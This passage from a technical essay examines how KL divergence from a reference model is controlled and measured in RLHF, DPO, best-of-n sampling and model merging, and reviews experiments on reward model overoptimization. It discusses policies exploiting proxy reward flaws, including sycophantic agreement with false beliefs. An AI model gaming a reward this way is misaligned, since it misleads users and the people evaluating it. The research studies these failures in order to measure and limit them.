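If the developer instead continues from the last policy and uses it as the new reference, the exponents from each round add. Fresh comparisons may then correct an earlier mistake. Suppose the first reward model gives agreement a bonus of one point and the second penalizes it by half a point. The first round leaves agreement at 40 percent, and the second lowers it to 29 percent.

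Resetting the reference within a run gives no such opportunity for correction. The reward model stays the same, so its errors enter the exponent again after every reset.

The reference and the starting weights are separate choices. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) gather new preference data in rounds but always keep the original model as the reference. They contrast this with a similar method by Tran and colleagues, which uses the previous iteration's policy as the reference, and liken that method to classic algorithms that maximize reward without regularization. The formula above supports the comparison, because β/k approaches zero with more rounds. With exact optimization, the starting weights would not affect the final policy. Real runs stop early, so a run that begins from the last policy can finish farther from the original reference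 than a run restarted from the original model with the same reference, reward and β.

A penalty can also point at both models. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), the optimum of each round is proportional to

π₀^w · π_t^(1−w) · exp(A/β)

where π_t is the current policy, w is the weight on the original reference, and A is the advantage, the response's reward minus a baseline for its prompt. Each round keeps a fraction 1 − w of the exponent accumulated so far and adds A/β. On an unchanging reward, the process therefore converges to the optimum of a single round from π₀ at coefficient wβ. With β = 1 and w = ½, agreement in the example goes to 40, 53 and 59 percent and levels off at 65. Refreshing without the original reference would carry it toward 100.

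Developers have good practical reasons to update the reference model during training. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) describes training in stages, where the preferred responses in late stages may have almost no probability under the original reference. A policy that learned to give those responses would have a very large KL from that model, and a fixed reference makes the training loss poorly behaved. Updating the reference at each stage keeps the log ratios moderate, but it removes the distance from the original model from the objective without reducing it.

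### Trust-region DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, but its loss still contains a reference model. Let m be how much the policy has widened the gap in log probability between the preferred and rejected responses, relative to the reference. The gradient from each pair is proportional to σ(−βm), where σ is the logistic function. This factor starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy learns to separate the pair, reaching 0.12 at β = 0.05 and m = 40 nats.

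Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, move the reference while this goes on, a method they call trust-region DPO. With θ for the policy's weights, it has two versions:

soft update, at every step: θ_ref ← α · θ + (1 − α) · θ_ref

hard update, every τ steps: θ_ref ← θ

Setting α = 0 gives ordinary DPO. A hard update resets m to zero and the push to 0.5, so pairs that had almost stopped influencing the policy start to change it again.

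For the Pythia models, Gorbatovski and colleagues mostly use α = 0.6 or τ = 512. At α = 0.6, the original model's share of the reference weights is 40 percent after one step and about 0.01 percent after ten, so the reference is practically the policy from a step or two earlier. Hard updates are much rarer. With τ = 512, a run replaces its reference only twice during one pass through their dialogue dataset, which takes about 1,256 steps.

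In an experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, trust-region DPO with β = 0.03 reached the same KL from the supervised fine-tuned model as ordinary DPO with β = 0.01. Someone who knew only the coefficients would have expected the trust-region model to stay much closer to its starting point.

At the same large KL, GPT-4 scored the trust-region models higher than ordinary DPO on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness, and ordinary DPO began to deteriorate at a shorter distance. Models the same number of nats from the original can therefore differ in quality depending on how they were trained. These scores come from only 150 provocative prompts, with GPT-4 standing in for human judges. Results also varied with how often the reference model was updated. With a hard update every 64 steps, the model lost 51 percent of its comparisons with ordinary DPO and won 30 percent. With an update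 every 1,024 steps, or once in the whole run, it won 43 percent and lost 35 percent.

### Averaging weights

Model merging combines trained models by arithmetic on their weights. Developers of released models do this too, including Meta for Llama 3. The simplest version is a weighted average,

θ_merged = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λ_Mθ_M

with merge weights λ that sum to one. If one ingredient is the model that training started from, the average becomes an interpolation back toward the start:

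θ(η) = (1 − η) · θ_start + η · θ_trained

A merged model's KL can't be calculated from its parents' KLs alone. Suppose we copy a network and shuffle the copy's hidden units together with their connections. The copy still computes the same function, so its KL from the original is zero. Averaging the original with itself changes nothing. Averaging it with the shuffled copy blends unrelated units and usually produces a different, often broken, model, even though both parents have a KL of zero in each case.

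Models fine-tuned from the same start rarely differ by a shuffle, and their averages tend to work well. Even so, the parents' KLs are not enough. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be two small changes in weights from the start. The KL of the midpoint from the start is approximately

¼ · (KL₁ + KL₂) + ¼ · δ₁ᵀFδ₂

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the model's probabilities. If each parent is 0.4 nats from the start, the midpoint can be anywhere between 0 nats, when the two changes cancel, and 0.4 nats, when they coincide. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of their weights would at least guarantee a KL no higher than the parents' average, but that means running every parent each time the assistant answers.

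Interpolation toward the start is more predictable as long as the change is small. The KL shrinks with η² and the gain in reward roughly with η, so at η = 0.3 about 9 percent of the KL and 30 percent of the gain remain. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, with KL dropping proportionally more than reward as η fell.

Their method averages weights at three points. During reinforcement learning, the reference is a moving average of the policy's own weights, updated at each step:

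θ_ref ← 0.99 · θ_ref + 0.01 · θ

When the separate runs finish, the method merges their policies. It then interpolates from the starting model toward the merged model, usually with η = 0.3, and the result becomes the starting model for the next iteration.

The first iteration lasts 9,000 steps, but the starting model's share of the moving average falls to 37 percent after 100 steps and below 1 percent after 500, so the penalty soon stops pulling the policy toward the supervised fine-tuned model. With that model as a fixed reference, reward leveled off at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and −0.46 for β = 0.01. With the moving average as the reference, a policy at β = 0.1 could keep moving away from the fine-tuned model and achieved a better tradeoff between reward and KL. With no penalty, the KL reached 200 after about 1,000 steps, and the run was stopped.

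Ramé and colleagues also found that whether merging raises or lowers KL depends on the merging formula. The weight changes from independent runs were nearly at right angles. If each change has length l, an ordinary average of two has length 0.71 l, and an average of five has length 0.45 l. The merged model is therefore closer to the starting point than the models it combines, and its KL is lower. Spherical interpolation, which WARP uses, follows an arc instead of a straight line and keeps the full length l. It gave higher rewards than ordinary averaging and raised the KL slightly.

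Movement still builds up across iterations despite the interpolation at the end of each one, because every new start lies 0.3 l from the previous one. After five iterations, the total change in weights is 1.5 l if all the changes point the same way, and 0.67 l if they are all at right angles. More movement stopped helping after the third iteration. In side-by-side comparisons with Mixtral 8x7B, another open model, the score rose from 0.13 after the first iteration to 0.18 after the third, then fell to 0.16 after the fourth and was 0.17 after the fifth.

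Merging can also produce the reference model. *Model Soup for Better RLHF* (Chegini et al., 2024) computes the KL penalty against a weight-averaged model and reports that this allows a larger KL deviation without a loss of stability, with better results than standard PPO on three open models. A KL figure from such a run measures the distance to a model that no single training run produced.

Other merging research doesn't report KL as its measure of change. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) interpolated between a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model before and after preference training. Interpolation gave a better tradeoff between reward and scores on reading, translation and common-sense tests than nearly all the alternatives they tried, including early stopping. This is good evidence that merging preserves abilities, but it doesn't establish how far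 the model moved in KL, because a model can keep its test scores and still answer every request in a new tone.

### Reconstructing the total

Anyone with both the original reference model and the final model can estimate the divergence between them directly from samples, without using the training history. Outsiders usually lack at least one of these models for a closed assistant, so they would have to estimate the divergence from the training record.

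That record would need to include every reference in order, with the step at which each one took over. It would also need the coefficients, reward models and reward scales, since the total depends on how much later rounds raised the rewards of earlier ones. The starting weights and length of each run matter because training stops short of the optimum. A single merge weight η is not always enough, since Lin and colleagues propose a version of merging with a different ratio for each part of the network. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) builds merging with the supervised fine-tuned model into every optimization step, so there is no separate merge to report.

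With all of this, an outsider could calculate what exact optimization would have produced up to the first merge. After that, someone has to build the merged model and measure it.

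## How best-of-n sampling and DPO optimize without a stated KL budget

Best-of-n sampling and DPO both steer a model's responses toward what raters prefer, but neither measures KL divergence. A developer using best-of-n chooses the number of draws, n, which sets a firm limit on how far responses can move from the reference model. DPO instead has a coefficient called β, the same name used for the KL penalty coefficient in RLHF, but choosing β alone doesn't set such a limit.

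### The distance that n allows

Best-of-n sampling returns whichever of n responses from the reference model has the highest reward. Let u be a response's rank by reward, as a fraction between 0 and 1. Selection multiplies that response's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 10, a response near the top becomes almost ten times as likely, and one at the median becomes about fifty times less likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives the usual formula:

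KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 1.40 nats for n = 10, 2.43 for n = 30 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Drawing 60,000 samples instead of 30 takes 2,000 times as much sampling compute but adds only 7.6 nats.

The formula assumes that no single response is likely enough to appear twice among the n draws. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that in general the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses. For any n, selection can at most return the better response every time, which is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats from the reference. The formula's error grows without limit because the formula itself keeps growing with n. The table also includes the earlier example in which the reference agrees with a false belief 20 percent of the time and the reward model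 favors agreement. For that example, we treat agreement and correction as the only two responses.

| n | Formula (nats) | True KL, two equally likely responses | True KL, 20 percent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| 30 | 2.43 | 0.69 | 1.60 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.69 | 1.61 |

The best-of-n KL formula is usually accurate for long answers. Beirami and colleagues show that its error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the likeliest response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 10 is below 0.0002 nats. One-word answers can easily be likelier than that, and at n = 60,000 the bound guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if no response is likelier than about one in 70 billion. For cases that fail these conditions, they propose an estimate based on n and the selected response's probability under the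 reference model. The estimate never exceeds the formula, and its average stayed above the true KL in tens of thousands of numerical trials, but they have not proved that it always does.

The upper bound holds for any reward model because best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. Best-of-n also limits the policy more strictly than a KL bound alone would, since no response can become more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With n = 60,000, a response with a reference probability of one in a million can reach at most about 6 percent. A policy trained by another method to the same 10 nats of KL could give that response about 76 percent of the time.

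We can translate n into a KL coefficient β. Because the factor uⁿ⁻¹ equals exp((n − 1) · ln u), best-of-n is the exact optimum of KL-regularized RLHF with reward ln u and β = 1/(n − 1) when no single response has an appreciable probability. For n = 10, β is 0.11. This β applies to the logarithm of a rank, so it isn't comparable to a β of 0.11 on a reward model's raw scores.

### Training on the selected responses

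When best-of-n selection happens at inference time, the model's weights don't change. The model's own KL from the reference is therefore zero, because the shift in outputs comes from the combination of the model, the reward model and n.

Developers can also fine-tune a model on the selected responses, as Meta did for Llama 2. The formula then bounds the divergence of the distribution that the training examples came from, but the trained model can end up closer to the reference or farther away. One light pass over the examples may barely change the model. Many passes over a single selected response per prompt may train the model to reproduce that response. If the response has 100 tokens and the reference assigned them an average log probability of −0.5, the model's divergence from the reference on that prompt is 50 nats, regardless of n. On new prompts, the divergence depends on how the model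 generalizes.

Over repeated rounds, the KL divergence from the original model can exceed the sum of the rounds' separate KL divergences, as it can when a developer refreshes the reference. If a model learns to reproduce best-of-10 exactly, applying best-of-10 to that model with the same reward model is equivalent to applying best-of-100 to the original. Three exact rounds of best-of-30 are likewise equivalent to best-of-27,000. The formula gives 9.2 nats for best-of-27,000, while adding 2.43 nats for each of the three rounds gives only 7.3.

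### From the KL-regularized optimum to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the closed form for the optimal policy in KL-regularized RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · ln(π_opt(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) + β · ln Z(x)

The constant Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute for real text. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. Replacing the optimal policy with the one in training gives a loss for each pair, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one:

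m = ln(π(y_w|x)/ρ(y_w|x)) − ln(π(y_l|x)/ρ(y_l|x))

loss = −ln σ(β · m)

DPO is supervised learning on a fixed set of comparisons. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' preferences, the comparisons cover every response, and the policy can represent any distribution, then minimizing the DPO loss gives the same policy as KL-regularized RLHF. The KL penalty is implicit only in this sense. Computing the actual divergence would require samples from the policy, which standard DPO never draws.

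The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so adding the same amount to both leaves the loss unchanged, even though the policy may have moved far from the reference. Suppose the reference gives each response in a pair a probability of 10 percent, and all other responses together 80 percent. The policies below all have m = ln 4 = 1.39.

| | Preferred | Rejected | All other responses | KL from reference (nats) |
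|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0 |
| Policy A | 16% | 4% | 80%, as before | 0.04 |
| Policy B | 1.6% | 0.4% | 98%, in the old proportions | 0.16 |
| Policy C | 1.6% | 0.4% | 98% on one response that the reference gives once in a million | 13.5 |

If 80 percent of raters prefer the first response and β = 1, then A, B and C all minimize the loss. In B and C, the preferred response is less likely than it was before training.

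The derivation allows no such freedom because it assumes that the data determine the log ratio between every pair of responses. The log probabilities could then differ only by a shift common to all responses, and the requirement that probabilities sum to one fixes that shift. A real dataset compares only a few responses per prompt, so the probabilities of the others depend on how the network generalizes.

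For example, *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared DPO with GRPO at several values of β and counted how often the model kept to a required output format on unfamiliar inputs. DPO failed badly at low β. The paper's explanation is that the preferred response can lose probability as long as the rejected one loses it faster, while the probabilities of all other responses change without supervision. GRPO did better, but it sampled from the policy throughout training and received a reward of −1 for every malformed output, so its advantage may come more from that direct penalty than from better control of KL.

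### What β does in DPO

The β in the DPO loss plays a different role from the β in the RLHF objective. Setting β to zero in the RLHF objective removes the KL penalty and leaves only the reward, while setting it to zero in DPO makes the loss a constant, ln 2, so the model has no gradient to learn from.

DPO's β scales the margin m. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that practitioners tune it as a parameter for stability and alignment strength. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it as the inverse temperature of a classifier that predicts which response raters prefer. If a fraction p of raters prefer the first response, the loss is lowest at

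m = ln(p/(1 − p)) / β

For p = 0.8, the best margin is 1.39 nats at β = 1 and 13.9 nats at β = 0.1. A larger β therefore reduces this one margin, provided the raters sometimes disagree.

When annotators never disagree about a pair of responses, the preference probability p is 1, and no finite reward margin can match it. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the optimal policy then gives the rejected response zero probability, however large the KL coefficient. Small samples often produce unanimous labels even when people disagree. If 80 percent of people prefer a response, a single vote makes the preference look unanimous, whichever response it favors, and three voters will all choose the preferred response 51 percent of the time.

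The KL divergence from such a push depends on the reference. In the 20 percent example, a policy that never agrees is 0.22 nats from the reference, and one that always agrees is 1.61 nats away. A policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of one in a million is 13.8 nats away.

In practice, β still influences where a DPO run ends, because it sets how quickly the weight on each pair's gradient, σ(−βm), shrinks as the margin m grows. The weight falls to 0.01 at a margin of 4.6 nats when β = 1, and at 46 nats when β = 0.1. It never reaches zero, so the number of training steps and the learning rate also affect the final distance from the reference model.

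In theory, classic RLHF has the same problem, since a reward model trained on unanimous votes should assign scores that are infinitely far apart. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that real reward models underfit and give finite scores, which keeps the KL penalty effective. DPO lacks that protection because it has no separate reward model. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), targets a finite margin even when the votes are unanimous. But the margin is a difference between two log ratios, so the IPO loss doesn't constrain a shift common to both.

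Some DPO variants change β during training. Lee and colleagues' method raises or lowers it slightly for each preference pair if doing so would separate the two responses more clearly, then uses the batch's average β as the baseline for the next batch. A configuration file would therefore give only the initial β.

### Two objections to the implicit penalty

DPO might fail because KL is the wrong thing to control, or because DPO doesn't control it. Huang and colleagues make the first argument, which also applies to RLHF. In a version of their example with specific numbers, a safe response has a true reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of 50 percent. Two rare responses have a probability of 0.5 percent each, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The remaining 49 percent goes to a filler response with a reward of 0. In 100 comparisons, there is a 13 percent chance that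 neither rare response appears, in which case you can't tell from the data which of them is good.

If training settles on the wrong one, the KL-regularized optimum at β = 0.1 gives the bad response 60 percent of the time, and the average true reward falls from 0.255 to 0.20. The safe response, which raters did see and often preferred, drops from 50 to 40 percent.

Their remedy, chi-squared preference optimization, changes one line of DPO, replacing ln z with z + ln z, where z is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. This penalizes large ratios much more heavily. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the KL-regularized optimum can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β), while the new optimum can multiply it by only about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. In the example, the change lowers the bad response's probability from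 60 percent to about 3 percent. Ordinary DPO with β raised to 0.2 lowers it only to 10 percent. Huang and colleagues also prove that in problems of this kind, even with the best β, DPO's error falls exponentially more slowly than the new method's as the data grow.

The second argument is specific to offline methods, which train on a fixed dataset. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, base it on coverage, meaning how well the responses in the data represent those that a policy might give. They first prove a limit for RLHF. If the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′, the optimal policy satisfies

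KL(π ‖ ρ) ≤ 2R′/β

The reference policy has no KL penalty, so a policy that beats it on the regularized objective must gain more reward than it loses to the penalty. The largest possible gain in reward is 2R′, which limits the policy's KL divergence from the reference to 2R′/β. With scores between −5 and 5 and β = 0.1, the limit is 100 nats. This is very loose, but it follows from settings a developer could publish. It also means the data need to cover only policies within that distance of the reference.

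DPO's implicit reward, β · ln(π/ρ), has no such range. Song and colleagues construct a case with three responses, one of which the reference never gives. Suppose β = 0.1 and the implicit reward is 0.01 too low on each of the other two. Each is then about 10 percent less likely than it should be, and the missing probability goes to the response the reference never gives. The KL is infinite even though the implicit reward is almost perfect on everything in the data. DPO comes with a guarantee only if the data cover every policy that training could return.

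Real language models give every sequence of tokens some probability, so an infinite KL won't occur. If the reference produced the third response once in a billion samples, the leak would add about 1.7 nats. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) also question whether DPO would ever produce such a policy, since the proof establishes only that the policy is consistent with a small error.

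They also show that full coverage wouldn't make DPO equivalent to RLHF. In their example, the reference gives three responses equally often, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, which can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and the third, DPO makes the first more likely. At β = 2, the probability of the second response, which is the best, falls from 33 to 19 percent and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.88, although the policy is only 0.08 nats from the reference. RLHF with the true reward could not do worse than the reference. A language model is much more flexible than this policy, but it still has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses.

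### Restoring some control

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain when the implicit penalty does work. For small margins, the DPO loss is approximately

ln 2 − βm/2 + β²m²/8

The second term increases the margin and the third limits it. If both responses in each pair come from the current policy, the third term pulls, on average, in the same direction as a true KL penalty. The policy and the reference are identical at the start of training, so pairs sampled from the reference meet this condition. As the policy moves away, the old pairs no longer represent it, and the third term can lower the probability of both responses in a pair. In a test with four possible responses, the third term's pull closely matched the KL penalty's at high β. At low β, the two diverged and could even point in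 opposite directions.

Sampling new pairs from the current policy restores the match between the data and the policy, but the new pairs need labels. Developers often avoid this extra labeling because the DPO loss can be computed for responses from any source. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counts this as an advantage of DPO, since the pairs can come from another model. Such pairs need not match the policy even at the start of training, so the link to KL may be missing from the beginning.

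Nguyen and colleagues instead keep the old pairs and multiply each pair's loss by the product of the two responses' probability ratios, policy over reference. If the policy has become ten times as likely to give each response, the pair's loss is multiplied by a hundred. On average this reproduces training on fresh samples, as long as the policy and the reference can give the same responses. The products vary enormously for long texts, so the method caps them, which introduces some bias. It also can't reweight a response that nobody sampled, and a response with a reference probability of one in a million has an 82 percent chance of being absent from 100,000 pairs.

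A more direct repair is to put a KL penalty back. Song and colleagues add one to DPO and compute it on fresh responses, which need no preference labels. They tested it on summaries of at most 53 tokens, with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Plain DPO ended 45 and 69 nats from the reference, or at least 0.8 and 1.3 nats per token. With the added penalty, the distances fell to 27 and 49 nats, and the win rates judged by GPT-4 rose from 42.2 to 46.4 percent and from 44.4 to 50.5 percent. DPO's implicit penalty had evidently allowed a good deal of unhelpful movement away from the reference, at least in these fairly small models.

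Other methods add a loss term for the absolute probability of responses in the data, so shifting both log ratios together changes the loss. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyzes a single preference pair and finds that a KL term over the dataset's responses gives the loss a finite optimum, which plain DPO lacks. But the analysis treats the two probability ratios as free variables, and a network can't set them independently of everything else. Huang and colleagues prove that adding a supervised likelihood term isn't guaranteed to prevent overoptimization unless the set of available policies satisfies a convexity condition that language models don't meet.

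Developers also have reasons to weaken the reference's role. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, describe a problem with pairs where the reference favors the rejected response. Suppose the reference's log probability for the preferred response is 3 nats lower than for the rejected one, and training narrows the gap to 1 nat. The policy still favors the wrong response, but m is already 2, and at β = 1 the push has dropped to 0.12. They found that the reference favored the rejected response in about 45 percent of pairs in a widely used dataset, even when it had already had preference training. Their method treats the reference as neutral on such pairs, and it improved on DPO's benchmark results by an average of 41 percent in relative terms. Other methods they survey, such as SimPO, drop the reference from the loss. A model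 trained that way still has a measurable KL from its starting point, but its recipe includes no coefficient for that distance.

### What an outsider could verify

When best-of-n runs at the time of the request, "the KL budget" can reasonably mean ln n − (n − 1)/n, measured from the model that writes the candidates. If a developer discloses n, this formula gives an upper bound on the KL divergence for any reward model. Anyone who can query the model with and without selection can test the disclosed n. For example, if the model agrees with a false belief 2 percent of the time without selection and 30 percent of the time with it, n must be at least 18.

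For a model trained with DPO, "KL budget" might refer to β, the margins on the training pairs, or the measured divergence from the reference. Policies A, B and C have the same β and the same margins, but their divergences lie between 0.04 and 13.5 nats, so only the measured divergence is a budget in the sense of a distance. This also holds for a model fine-tuned on best-of-n responses. As with iterated RLHF, anyone who has the weights of both the reference and the final model can estimate the divergence.

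The two models' outputs are enough to put a lower bound on the final model's KL divergence from the reference. If the reference agrees with a false belief 20 percent of the time and the final model 83 percent, the divergence on those prompts is at least 0.91 nats, whatever the training method. This bound could refute a claim that the model stayed within 0.5 nats on every prompt, but no such bound could confirm the claim, because unmeasured differences might add any amount. An outsider who can query only the finished assistant can't establish even the lower bound, because they have no reference rate.

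## Controlled experiments on KL, overoptimization and repeated training

Theory cannot settle any claim about a KL budget until the reward model, the reference and the prompts are specified. In a controlled experiment, researchers choose all three, train the same model to many KL distances from the reference, and score it at each one. The experiment's value as evidence about a budget depends on the five conditions set out earlier: the reference is known, KL is measured, the reward is fixed, only the budget varies, and the outcome is judged independently.

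### A reward model in place of human raters

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced a design that many later experiments follow in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They scored pairs of responses with this model and labeled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

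The policies were GPT-3 models, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, that had already learned from human demonstrations. Gao and colleagues optimized them with PPO, usually without a KL penalty, or with best-of-n sampling for n up to 60,000. Under both methods the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted two curves:

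best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b, which the paper calls α and β, depend on the method and the reward model. The paper's β is not the KL coefficient. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the scores out to about 10 nats.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and loses its whole gain at four times the peak's KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and loses its whole gain at 7.4 times the peak's KL. In the reinforcement learning runs, the same value of a fit all proxy sizes, while b shrank smoothly as the proxies grew. The reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to b, so a safe distance can depend heavily on the quality of the reward model. For illustration, if b fell by a quarter, from a/3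 to a/4, the best stopping distance would rise from 55 to 403 nats.

Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at nearly the same KL.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline, because if the proxy score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in proxy score would be real and quality would never fall.

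The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can look different. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", and best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes. The proxy scored the tornado sentence far higher than "A sponge" (0.90 against 0.23), but the gold model scored it far lower (−0.34 against 0.48). Best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes, which had the highest gold score of all, 0.55.

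### What the penalty added

Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. The KL of best-of-n grows roughly with the logarithm of n, while the KL of reinforcement learning without a penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how much two methods have optimized a policy. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

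To test the KL penalty, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size and varied the coefficient. The gold score depended only on the KL the policy reached. A larger coefficient made a run level off sooner, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the run early. At any given KL, the penalized policies had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. In this experiment, the penalty limited how far the policy moved but did not steer it toward better responses. This fits how Wang and colleagues describe KL control, as a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage a faulty reward can do but does not fix the reward.

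Gao and colleagues were less confident in this result than in the fitted curves because it showed signs of being particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate). PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, which slows its drift from the original model even when the KL coefficient is zero. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and the researchers did not know why.

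The experiment meets the first four conditions but only partly meets the fifth. The gold model is independent of the proxy, but it also labeled the proxy's training data. The experiment defines the gold model's scores as the truth, so it can't detect mistakes that raters make. If the gold model gave flattery higher scores, a more sycophantic policy would count as an improvement.

### The same shape without a reward model

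In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. IPO has a fixed target margin, while SLiC stops pushing a pair apart once the margin is large enough. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using about 92,000 preference pairs. They ran each method at each model size with seven values of β, for a total of 63 combinations. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

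Win rates rose and then fell with increasing KL for all three methods. Runs with lower β ended farther from the reference model, and those with the loosest KL budgets often did best after only a quarter of the training data. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much farther from its reference than the larger models did and began to deteriorate almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. DPO and SLiC showed similar trends on Gemma 2 2B with a different dataset.

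The reinforcement learning formula fit these win rates with half the error of a curve quadratic in KL. However, a curve quadratic in the square root of KL, the form Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall but don't favor either equation. A win rate near 50 percent on 256 prompts has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the exact position of a peak is uncertain.

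The usual training statistics were poor predictors of the decline. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor how accurately the model ranked preferred responses above rejected ones was closely related to the win rate.

To study length bias, Rafailov and colleagues measured how well a response's length predicted the log ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. Length explained more of this ratio in smaller models and in models trained with tighter KL budgets. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity or a tight KL budget relies on the simplest features in the data. The result is only weak evidence against the claim that a tighter budget always means less exploitation, because the statistic measures what share of the policy's change is related to length. A policy that has barely changed could have a high share and still write answers of nearly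 normal length.

A version of DPO that corrects for length changed the tradeoff between win rate and KL but did not remove the decline, and at low KL it did worse than standard DPO.

A toy experiment with a small decision tree gave more direct evidence of how these methods go wrong. The researchers trained a small network on three example paths through the tree and a single preference between two of them. With β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, all three methods moved substantial probability to paths absent from the data. The DPO loss does not constrain this kind of movement.

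The summarization experiments meet the conditions on the reference policy, measured KL and variation in the KL budget. They use a fixed preference dataset instead of a fixed reward. Their judge, GPT-4, is more independent than Gao and colleagues' gold model because it had no part in labeling the training pairs, though its preferences may still differ from those of human readers.

### Four rounds with new preference data

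Gao and colleagues also used their reinforcement learning curve to predict the effect of iterated RLHF. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. Adding up k copies of the curve, each at a distance of d/k, gives

gold score = d · (a − b · ln d + b · ln k)

The last term is the benefit of the new reward models. With four rounds, the peak would be at 16 times the KL of the single-round peak, with four times the gain. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the square root of KL adds up across rounds, which is roughly true when small steps all go in the same direction. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became too short.

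In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy. In each round, the policy answered 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a new proxy with 70 or 160 million parameters. PPO then optimized the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

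The KL penalty coefficient β stayed at 0.0001 throughout. At a KL distance of 200 nats, the penalty subtracts only 0.02 points from the reward, so it barely constrained the policies. The distance varied because the researchers measured it at intervals during training.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats of KL and fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the supervised fine-tuned model kept positive gold scores even at high KL. Training each proxy on the preference data from all rounds so far gave the best results, with the clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats.

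The extra data from pooling four rounds does not fully explain the fourth proxy's success. A proxy trained only on the newest round's data also avoided the collapse, with no more data than the first-round proxy had. Comparisons of the current policy's own responses therefore helped even when the amount of data stayed the same, and pooling added a further gain.

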